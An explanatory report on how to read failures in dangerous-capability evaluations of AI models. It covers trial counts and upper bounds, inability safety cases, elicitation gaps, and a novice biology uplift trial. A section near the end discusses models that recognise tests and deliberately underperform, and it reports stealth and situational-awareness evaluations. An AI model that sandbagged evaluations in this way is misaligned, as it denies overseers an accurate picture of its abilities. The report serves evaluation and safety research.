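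The level of concern depends partly on how many times an attacker can try. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker could make 1,000 attempts and a developer wanted to keep the chance of any success below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 20,000. Evaluators would need more than 58,000 straight failures to show this. That might be feasible with short questions, but it is not feasible with long cyber tasks such as AISI's simulated company network, where a single run could use 100 million tokens. Even 299 runs of that length would use almost 30 billion tokens.

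The 5% standard is a convention, and a more serious danger may call for a stricter one. Kaur derives the standard from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model equally likely to be either. To justify release, a clean result must then be 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts if "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, and about 92,000 if "unsafe" means 1 in 10,000 and "safe" is again half.

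### What a strict test costs

A test that dangerous models seldom pass can also reject many safe ones. Suppose a developer is worried about success rates of 5% or more and rules them out only if the model fails 59 attempts in a row. A model with a true success rate of 1% is well below that level, but it has only a 55% chance of failing all 59 attempts. In the other 45% of cases it succeeds at least once, so the developer cannot rule out a rate of 5% or more.

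More trials solve this problem because they let evaluators tolerate a few successes. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass each test below at most 5% of the time.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

Evaluators have to choose a row in advance. Suppose they run 59 trials and, if they see one success, run 34 more in the hope of passing the 93-trial test. A model with a true success rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

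Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the general form of this test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, p₀, and may claim that the capability is absent only if k successes in n trials would be too few to fit that assumption. The formula for zero successes is the case k = 0. The paper derives exact tests for finite numbers of trials and power curves, which show how likely a model with a given true rate is to pass.

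They also propose a way to stop early without raising the error rate. In a sequential probability ratio test, evaluators compare how likely the results are under two possible success rates after every trial. Suppose the rates are 5% and 1%. A failure is slightly more likely at 1%, so it multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by about 1.04. A success is five times as likely at 5%, so it divides the ratio by five. The evaluators stop and declare the capability absent if the ratio reaches 19 to 1, or stop and raise the alarm if it falls to 1 to 19. A model that never succeeds passes after 72 trials. One with a true rate of 1% needs roughly 115 on average, compared with 181 in a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

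A developer who tests many capabilities has more chances to be wrong. If a model were exactly at the 5% level on each of 20 capabilities, 59-trial tests would wrongly clear it on at least one of them about 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out, divides the permitted error among the tests. Each of the 20 tests would then require 117 failures in a row, and a model with a true rate of 1% would pass any one of them only 31% of the time. The other, the Simes correction, is less strict because it ranks the results by strength and considers them together.

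*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* seems to conflict with this when it warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, but the two papers start from opposite assumptions. An uplift study usually starts by assuming that the model gives no help, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the capability is present, so a stricter test makes safety harder to claim.

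Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. They do not name these evaluations in their abstract. A small number of failures can exclude very little. GPT-6 Astra's seven failures on the hardest level of Irregular's FrontierCyber test give an upper bound of 35% on its success rate. Evaluators would need 29 straight failures to show that the rate is below Irregular's example pass mark of 10%.

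### When sixty runs are not sixty trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the tasks represent the ones evaluators care about. Repeated runs on a few tasks break the first assumption. If evaluators run a model ten times on each of six tasks and it fails all 60 runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 5% on its success rate. But if the model always solves a third of all tasks of this kind and never solves the rest, its true success rate across such tasks is 33%, and there is a 9% chance that all six test tasks are ones it cannot solve. In that case it will fail every run, however many times evaluators repeat the tasks.

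Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the results on the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 60 runs provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 9%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is only 11 and the bound is about 24%. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in place of the number of runs is a rough guide, and recommends a model that represents the similarity directly.

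When the model fails every time, the results do not vary, so evaluators cannot estimate ρ from them. They need an estimate from another source, such as an earlier model's results on the same tasks, or they have to assume a cautiously high value. Failures can also share a cause unrelated to the tasks. If a tool the model needs is broken, every run fails, and all the runs together count as one observation about the tool.

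Human testers who adapt as they go raise a similar problem. An expert might ask a model a hundred questions, basing each one on the previous answer. Kaur counts this as one trial because the questions are not independent. A second trial would have to start again, with a different expert or at least no shared information.

Published reports often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. In the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, Kaur found 4 harmful cases reported among 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful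 cases and trials. None of the nine documents reported how closely related the trials were.

More runs do not help if the tasks are unrepresentative. A model might fail every question on a test and succeed on the questions an attacker would ask, and the formula does not rule this out. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them. They show that for tests across several environments, the number of samples required depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. Attackers also don't choose tasks at random. A model with a low average success rate may be reliable at one type of attack, and an attacker who discovers this will use that type.

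### The inability argument

To get from a bound on test performance to a conclusion about harm, a developer can make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. The simplest version is the inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause the harm even with no safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

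*Safety Cases* sets out six premises for the argument. They are easiest to follow through the example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, where a developer wants to show that its model cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.

The developer first needs a red team, whose members play the part of attackers, to list the ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause harm. The team will miss some, because governments keep certain methods of attack secret and AI may make new ones possible. The template recommends concentrating on the easiest routes to harm, since a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones, and watching for new kinds of attack after release. But harm may come faster than the developer can react, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

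The red team then has to find proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to cause the harm. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges. Failure on these supports the argument only if they test something the attacker needs and are no harder than the real work. A developer under commercial pressure could choose tasks at which its model happens to do badly. The pass mark may also be wrong if nobody has measured how non-experts and apprentices score without AI. Published reports often omit this link between test and danger. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety.

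The model must also fail the proxy tasks after fine-tuning (further training on worked solutions). The upper bound is the evidence for this, so any doubts about the number of trials and their independence apply here. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. That may be false if the examples were poor or the model deliberately underperformed, and *Safety Cases* acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand well when the assumption holds.

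Even a correct result can go out of date, because the model may learn from its interactions and, if the weights are public, anyone can train it further. The developer therefore has to argue that the model will remain incapable for as long as people use it. A developer that keeps the weights secure can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary.

The last premise is that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who might misuse the model. Real attackers may have more time and better material. A government, for example, might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Users also discover techniques that no tester anticipated. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers, substantially improved what language models could do. To defend the premise, a developer has to say who the likely attackers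 are, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

The whole argument can be shaky even if each premise is plausible. If each of the six had an independent 95% chance of being true, all six would be true only 74% of the time. If any premise is false, the tests no longer establish inability, though a catastrophe need not follow. The template treats its claims as either true or false and suggests later research on attaching probabilities to them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal about AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They concede that developers cannot yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions their arguments need.

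The premises also explain a disagreement about what capability tests can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* denies that evaluations can establish upper limits on capabilities. The formula provides an upper limit for the tasks, prompts and tools in the test, but any limit on what the model could do in an attacker's hands is only as reliable as the other premises.

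### Why the argument needs a margin of safety

With a margin of safety, the inability argument can hold even if its premises are moderately wrong. Suppose experts believe that a model would become dangerous if it could solve 50% of a set of tasks. The developer thinks that attackers might get 15 points more out of the model than its own testers did, and that new tools could add another 15 while the model is in use. The developer should therefore act at 20%, and should compare that threshold with the upper bound on the model's score rather than the raw score. A model that solves 12 of 80 tasks scores 15%, but the 95% upper bound is about 23%, so the developer cannot yet say that the model is below 20%. These allowances are guesses, and the argument is weak if a slightly larger guess would change the conclusion.

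Easier versions of the dangerous task are a good way to measure how far a model is from being able to do it. A model that can find a software flaw only when told which file to examine is still far from attacking a real company by itself, while one that can find and exploit flaws unaided in a realistic network is much closer. Both would score zero on a test with only the hardest task. Easier tasks also reduce the number of trials required. If a whole attack depends on one step and the model succeeds at that step less than 5% of the time, it cannot complete the attack more often than that, unless the attacker gets the step done some other way.

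*Safety Cases* gives GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as an example of a system with a very large margin. It was so limited that no plausible improvement in prompts or tools would have made it catastrophic. A developer could be wrong about several premises and still correctly conclude that GPT-2 couldn't cause a catastrophe. This room for error shrinks as models approach a threshold. The AI Security Institute advises placing less confidence in the inability argument as scores get closer to the threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests reflect real ability and whether the threshold is in the right place.

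Tests can also fall behind the models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* presents a mathematical model in which evaluators estimate how dangerous a system is from the highest level of danger their tests detect. This estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they miss a crossed threshold is e^(−rd), where r is their sensitivity and d is how far the model has gone past the threshold. When r × d is 0.5, the tests miss the crossing 61% of the time. The chance of a miss falls to 5% only when r × d reaches 3, so with insensitive tests a model may be far past the threshold before anyone notices. The paper recommends investing both in tests near the current frontier and in tests for more severe dangers.

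*Safety Cases* rates capability tests as potentially strong evidence that weak systems are safe, but gives them a low rating for scalability, or how well they would work for much more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. For some models and threats, developers can already no longer argue that a model is safe because it fails the test. OpenAI cannot make this argument about GPT-6 Astra's threat to hardened systems. Anthropic could still make it about Claude Mythos 5.2 and the company's second biology threshold, but without a published trigger score, outsiders cannot judge how far the model is from that threshold.

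Developers of highly capable models have to rely more on safeguards, such as monitoring and access restrictions. Their safety arguments usually still include some claim that the model is unable to cause a particular harm. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer who relies on safeguards against human misuse must also argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. To support that claim, the developer needs separate proxy tasks, enough independent trials and a margin of safety.

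## Whether the model was tested hard enough

Even a long run of failures is weak evidence of what a model can't do if the test set-up held it back. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a published report may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to get past.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Most of the techniques are ordinary, such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, picking the best of several answers, or running it in software that lets it act, see the result and try again. AISI calls the work part science and part craft, and warns that methods often transfer poorly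 from one model or task to another.

### How a set-up lowers a score

A model can lose points on a test through accidental faults, such as giving up too early or formatting its answer incorrectly. Zach Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that real users can fix such problems, so a score lowered by them understates what those users would get from the model.

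Other limits are deliberate. Developers often allow a model only one attempt at each task. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. By 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic was giving models a single attempt. A small computing budget can have a similar effect. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit.

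Extra attempts should count only if the user could tell which one worked. An attacker can usually see whether an attack succeeded, but a novice with ten different answers to a laboratory question may not know which is right.

Safeguards can also hide ability, as with the refusals that separated GPT-Rosalind-6 from GPT-6 Astra. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders who test only the released product face its guardrails, and that limits on the number of requests may prevent them from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful.

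### From 5% to 100% on the same test

The best-documented gap is in cybersecurity. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) included tests of whether models could exploit flaws in small, computer-generated programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on one category, buffer overflows. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores across all models and tests that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt" cyber attack and defence.

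Meta's original test used each model's default settings. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically difficult because the model had to answer in a fixed format without writing out any reasoning, and could not try its answer on the program first. They built a system called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, examine and run the program with the tools a human researcher would use, and have its answers checked automatically. They also repeated Meta's test with more attempts.

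| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Naptime | 71% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Extra attempts alone raised the score to only 20%. Every one of those successes was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score in the original set-up to level off at around 50%. An evaluator who had varied only the number of attempts might still have concluded that the model was weak.

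Even so, Glazunov and Brand did not consider the model a serious threat. They wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Every program in the test is short and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of the real work is knowing where to look in a large system. Later that year, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reported that Meta's own model, Llama 3 405B, did better than the models it was compared with on a related task but also had no "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

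Better elicitation therefore changed the strength of the evidence but not the verdict. Meta's conclusion about 2024 models may well have been right, but a score of 5% did not support it. The test could not have supported the opposite conclusion either. Its designers had written that a model reliably solving such tests would mark a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo then solved a whole category of them, but experts saw no such breakthrough.

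### Disputed scores in AI research

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has published widely used RE-Bench results. A weak starting solution scores 0 and a good human-written solution scores 1.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Stein-Perlman. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, gives 0.73 for the same model, after the company recalculated the result with METR's methodology. Under that method, evaluators set a total working time, such as 32 hours, and take the best result from as many runs as fit into it. On one task, where the model cannot see its own score, Google DeepMind averages the runs instead, because the model could not pick out the best one.

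The new number is in tension with the old reasoning. The corrected card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and cites its "poor median performance" as grounds for ruling out a substantial acceleration of AI research. Both figures can be true, since a model's typical run may be poor while its best run is good. But a laboratory that wants faster research can discard the poor runs and keep the good one, so a poor median gives little reassurance and the best run is the better guide to the danger.

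Google DeepMind later gave a stronger reason for its verdict. It had set its alert threshold for RE-Bench above human performance because it expects AI systems to catch up with people first on short tasks that need little context. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended developers' high thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that weak elicitation matters less because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. That may be correct, but it is a different argument, which depends on the test being much easier than the real work. The developer has to defend that claim with evidence other than the score.

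Anthropic's results on part of RE-Bench also raise the question of whether the model was tested hard enough. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. Using METR's set-up instead of Anthropic's raised the score by 0.30, far more than the 0.03 gained by using the newer model.

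Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, though he allows that there may be a good reason for it. The Google case suggests that the two organisations may instead have counted attempts differently. Either way, how close Sonnet 3.7 appeared to be to a threshold depended more on who tested it than on which model was tested.

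These scores are now outdated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's logs, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97, but this is a pass-or-fail score that cannot be compared with the earlier figures.

### Checks that make a failure informative

The simplest check is to read the transcripts. Suppose a model fails 100 attempts, but the transcripts show that a tool crashed in 60 of them. Only 40 attempts tested the model, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 7%, compared with 3% if all 100 had been valid. The evaluators should repair the tool and rerun the 60. In its checklist, AISI tells its researchers to detect and fix such "egregious failures", to run a pilot study first, and to record negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

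Google describes its own review of the runs in an appendix to the model card. For RE-Bench, reviewers looked at the best, median and worst runs. For each set of cyber tests, they examined at least one successful run, and looked at a failed run only if there were no successes. This is a reasonable way to catch cheating, and they found no obvious cases. It is less useful for showing that failures were genuine, because a broken tool or a rejected format would appear in the failed runs.

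A review can also reveal that elicitation has made a model look more capable than it is. In a second category of Meta's tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution. After they removed it, the score fell to 55%.

Evaluators use ablations to find out which parts of a set-up matter. They change one feature at a time, such as a tool, the prompt or the number of attempts, and measure the difference. In the buffer-overflow test, neither the original prompt nor the first Naptime prompt told the model that it needed to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to say so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%. When such a small change has such a large effect, the earlier score mostly measured the prompt. If a dozen reasonable changes barely alter a score, evaluators have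 more reason to trust it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under alternative conditions, along with the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs.

Evaluators can also plot the score against the resources they gave the model. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has not reached the limit of the model's ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 60% of the problems in the second category, easy solutions included, with 20 attempts and 68% with 40. When Glazunov and Brand kept 20 attempts but doubled the steps allowed in each, it solved 76%.

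A flat curve is more reassuring, but only about the set-up that produced it. On the corrected version of those problems, GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt scored 32% after both 10 and 20 attempts, but the same model reached 55% with Naptime. An evaluator who used only the original prompt could have mistaken 32% for the model's ceiling. Evaluators therefore need to see the curve flatten under the best set-up they can build, and to vary more than one resource.

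Finally, they should test a version of the model without refusals and with its filters switched off. Developers can make such "helpful-only" versions by leaving out the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. If this version fails a task, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, whereas the released version may fail because of its safeguards. In that case, the result is reassuring only until someone gets around them.

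### Whether outsiders had enough access and time

A developer under pressure to release a model benefits from a low score, so a null result from an independent tester should count for more than the developer's own. How much more depends on the tester's access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further on chosen examples. White-box access lets testers examine and alter the internals fully.

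Each step makes a null result stronger evidence. Reading the model's written reasoning helps testers tell a refusal from a genuine failure. With access to the probabilities behind each answer, testers can see how likely the model was to give the right answer without sampling it hundreds of times. Further training can bring out abilities that no prompt did. Charnock and colleagues also cite work in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

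Time is often the tighter limit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tools for the model, adapt their tests to it or repeat the runs that went wrong. Short access therefore weakens the evidence from a model's failures much more than the evidence from its successes. A dangerous success still counts if testers had only a few days, while a failure may come from a fault in the testing that they would have fixed with more time.

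Testers with more access could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, so the tested version may differ from the one people eventually use. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of the security risks with controlled access, confidentiality agreements and other measures common in audited industries. If a developer will not grant more access, it can at least share its own results. OpenAI once gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was better than nothing, but METR could not use it to check how well OpenAI had tested the model.

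### Models that recognise a test

All these checks assume that the model is trying. A model might recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and do worse than it could. But it may also recognise a test and still do its best, so evaluators can compare its scores on equally difficult tasks that it did and did not identify as tests.

If a model does hold back, its failures on the trials it recognises as tests are not evidence that it lacks the capability. Suppose it fails 60 independent trials, which would normally put an upper bound of 5% on its success rate. If it recognised half of them and failed those on purpose, only 30 trials count and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognised 80%, the bound is about 22%. It is hard to establish what share the model recognised. Evaluators can count how often it mentions in its written reasoning that it may be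 in a test, but this count is a minimum because the model could recognise other tests without mentioning it.

Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception in tests might have reflected either good behaviour or awareness of being tested. In capability tests, the concern grows as models improve. A broken tool affects weak and strong models alike, but deliberate underperformance takes skill, so it is most likely to distort the results of the most capable models, which evaluators most need to understand.

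Some developers measure that skill directly. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 challenges on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances, and 5 on stealth, the ability to act without raising suspicion. The model failed 8 of the 11 situational awareness challenges in all 50 attempts at each. It solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges, succeeding in about 45% and 35% of attempts, which is similar to how often people succeed. Google concluded that the model was not yet capable of seriously undermining human control. The result also gives some reason to take the model's failures on other tests at face value, since it is unlikely to underperform strategically if it seldom understands its situation.

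A model that can hide its abilities could also hide that ability from a test. Further training and examination of the model's internals partly address this problem, because neither depends entirely on the model performing as well as it can. A reassuring result also goes out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, and its failures are no evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

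### How much effort is enough

Someone can always object that evaluators missed the prompt or tool that would have worked. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws and that anyone who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. Some evidence supports the objection. Naptime's scores were still rising when its designers stopped testing, and Charnock and colleagues observe that testers can sample only a small fraction of possible inputs. But if the objection were always accepted, every null result would be worthless, and developers would have to treat every model as dangerous, including GPT-2.

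Evaluators need to match only the effort that the actor in the threat model could make, plus a margin of safety. AISI already uses elicitation in this way. Malicious actors differ in their technical ability, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can buy. Their knowledge of the subject affects both the prompts they write and the answers they recognise as good. The small group in McCaslin and colleagues' example, with undergraduate science degrees and $15,000, could ask a model thousands of questions but probably could not build and run an elaborate system of cooperating AI agents. If a model still fails when evaluators use a good deal more than such a group could plausibly assemble, that is evidence that the group could not get the model to succeed, even if a government laboratory could get further.

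This answers the objection for some threat models, provided that the developer describes the actor before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can choose an actor weak enough to make any null result look adequate. The actor's resources also grow after release. Building Naptime took expert knowledge, but running such a system takes much less once somebody has published it. The developer therefore needs to assess what the actor could do with the best tools likely to be available while the model is in use.

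The margin between the score that triggers action and the score considered dangerous has to cover how much more users can get out of the model than the test did, and it can only do that if the original test was competent. A developer that acts at 20% when it thinks 50% is dangerous has allowed for a user who gets two and a half times as much out of the model. That might cover a better prompt or a larger budget, but it would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 2% to 71%, or the recalculation that multiplied Gemini 2.5 Pro's score almost fivefold.

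The reply is weakest when the actor has few limits, for example when the actor is a well-funded state or the model's weights are public. It also does not apply when the feared actor is the model itself. Evaluators then have to estimate the model's own best performance, and they learn little about that by matching the skill of a human user.

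## Results that leave the question open

Evaluators can design a test well, bring out the model's best performance and still not learn whether a dangerous capability is present. The simplest way to recognise such a result is by its confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval contains both zero and the smallest effect of interest, the model may give no help, or it may give enough to call for action.

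Suppose evaluators decide in advance that they would want stronger safeguards if a model raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points. Several results are then possible.

| 95% interval for the gain | What follows |
|---|---|
| −4 to 6 points | Any gain is too small to matter (rule-out result) |
| −7 to 19 points | The model may give no help or a worrying amount (inconclusive result) |
| 2 to 8 points | The help is real but below the level of concern |
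| 3 to 22 points | The help is real, but may or may not reach the level of concern |
| 12 to 30 points | The help is above the level of concern (rule-in result) |

Researchers would report both of the first two results as "no significant difference", although only the first is reassuring. People then shorten the phrase to "no difference" and treat an inconclusive result as a null result. This mistake is especially easy to make when nobody has stated a smallest effect of interest, because readers have nothing to compare the upper end of the interval with.

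In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave biology questions to 50 experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. Experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both of these early studies were small enough to miss a real benefit. They also tested only planning and finding information, so they left open whether a model could help someone do the laboratory work.

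### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Luca Righetti's 2024 post outlined a randomised trial in which non-experts would try to make a harmless virus with or without an AI mentor. In the summer of 2025, he helped run a similar trial with Active Site, a research non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with low-risk materials and almost no instructions.

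The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half. If just three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

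The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval does not exclude that ratio, but the data do exclude a 40% success rate with AI. At that rate, about 31 of the 77 people in the AI group would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been far below one in a billion. Only four succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with any rate above about 13%.

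The difference between the groups was 1.4 percentage points in favour of the internet, with an interval from 9.9 points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. This excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. AI could still have doubled the success rate, because so few people succeeded in either group that a doubling would add only a few points.

Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how large an effect would call for action. A government whose threshold is a gain of 10 points can treat the trial as ruling out that gain for these tasks, these novices and the models of mid-2025, but one that would act on a gain of 5 points, or on any doubling, still can't tell whether to act. The trial's planned effect was a forecast of how much the models would help, so it doesn't establish how much help would be dangerous. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not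 agree on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

The low success rates also left the trial with much less statistical power than planned. The researchers had chosen its size to give a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference. Using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, they would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had.

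### Signs of a smaller effect

The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, lists the success rates.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
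| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with an interval for the gain of −1.8 to 28.1 points, which leans towards a benefit but includes zero. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain was 17 points and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out 25 of the randomly assigned participants, and those who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

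Hong and colleagues then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are far from independent. Within a task, nobody can reach the fifth step without passing the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps even if the models give no further help. Under a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

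The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a model that accounted for differences in people's skill and task difficulty. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Pooling shifted the best estimate from a slight reduction in success to a modest increase, but the interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the result is still inconclusive for anyone who would act on a doubling.

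### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The ratios below are one prediction divided by the other.

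| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The experts overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help. All three forecasts for the AI group were too high, and the data exclude even the superforecasters' 16%. The trial could not show whether the experts were also wrong about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances, because every ratio in the table lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

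The forecasters changed their views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. Such a small change seems about right for a result that excludes a large absolute gain but leaves much else uncertain. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

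They expected the AI group's success rate in a real repeat to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, and the internet group stays at about 6%, another trial of the same size will probably be inconclusive even in 2030.

### Four readings of the same result

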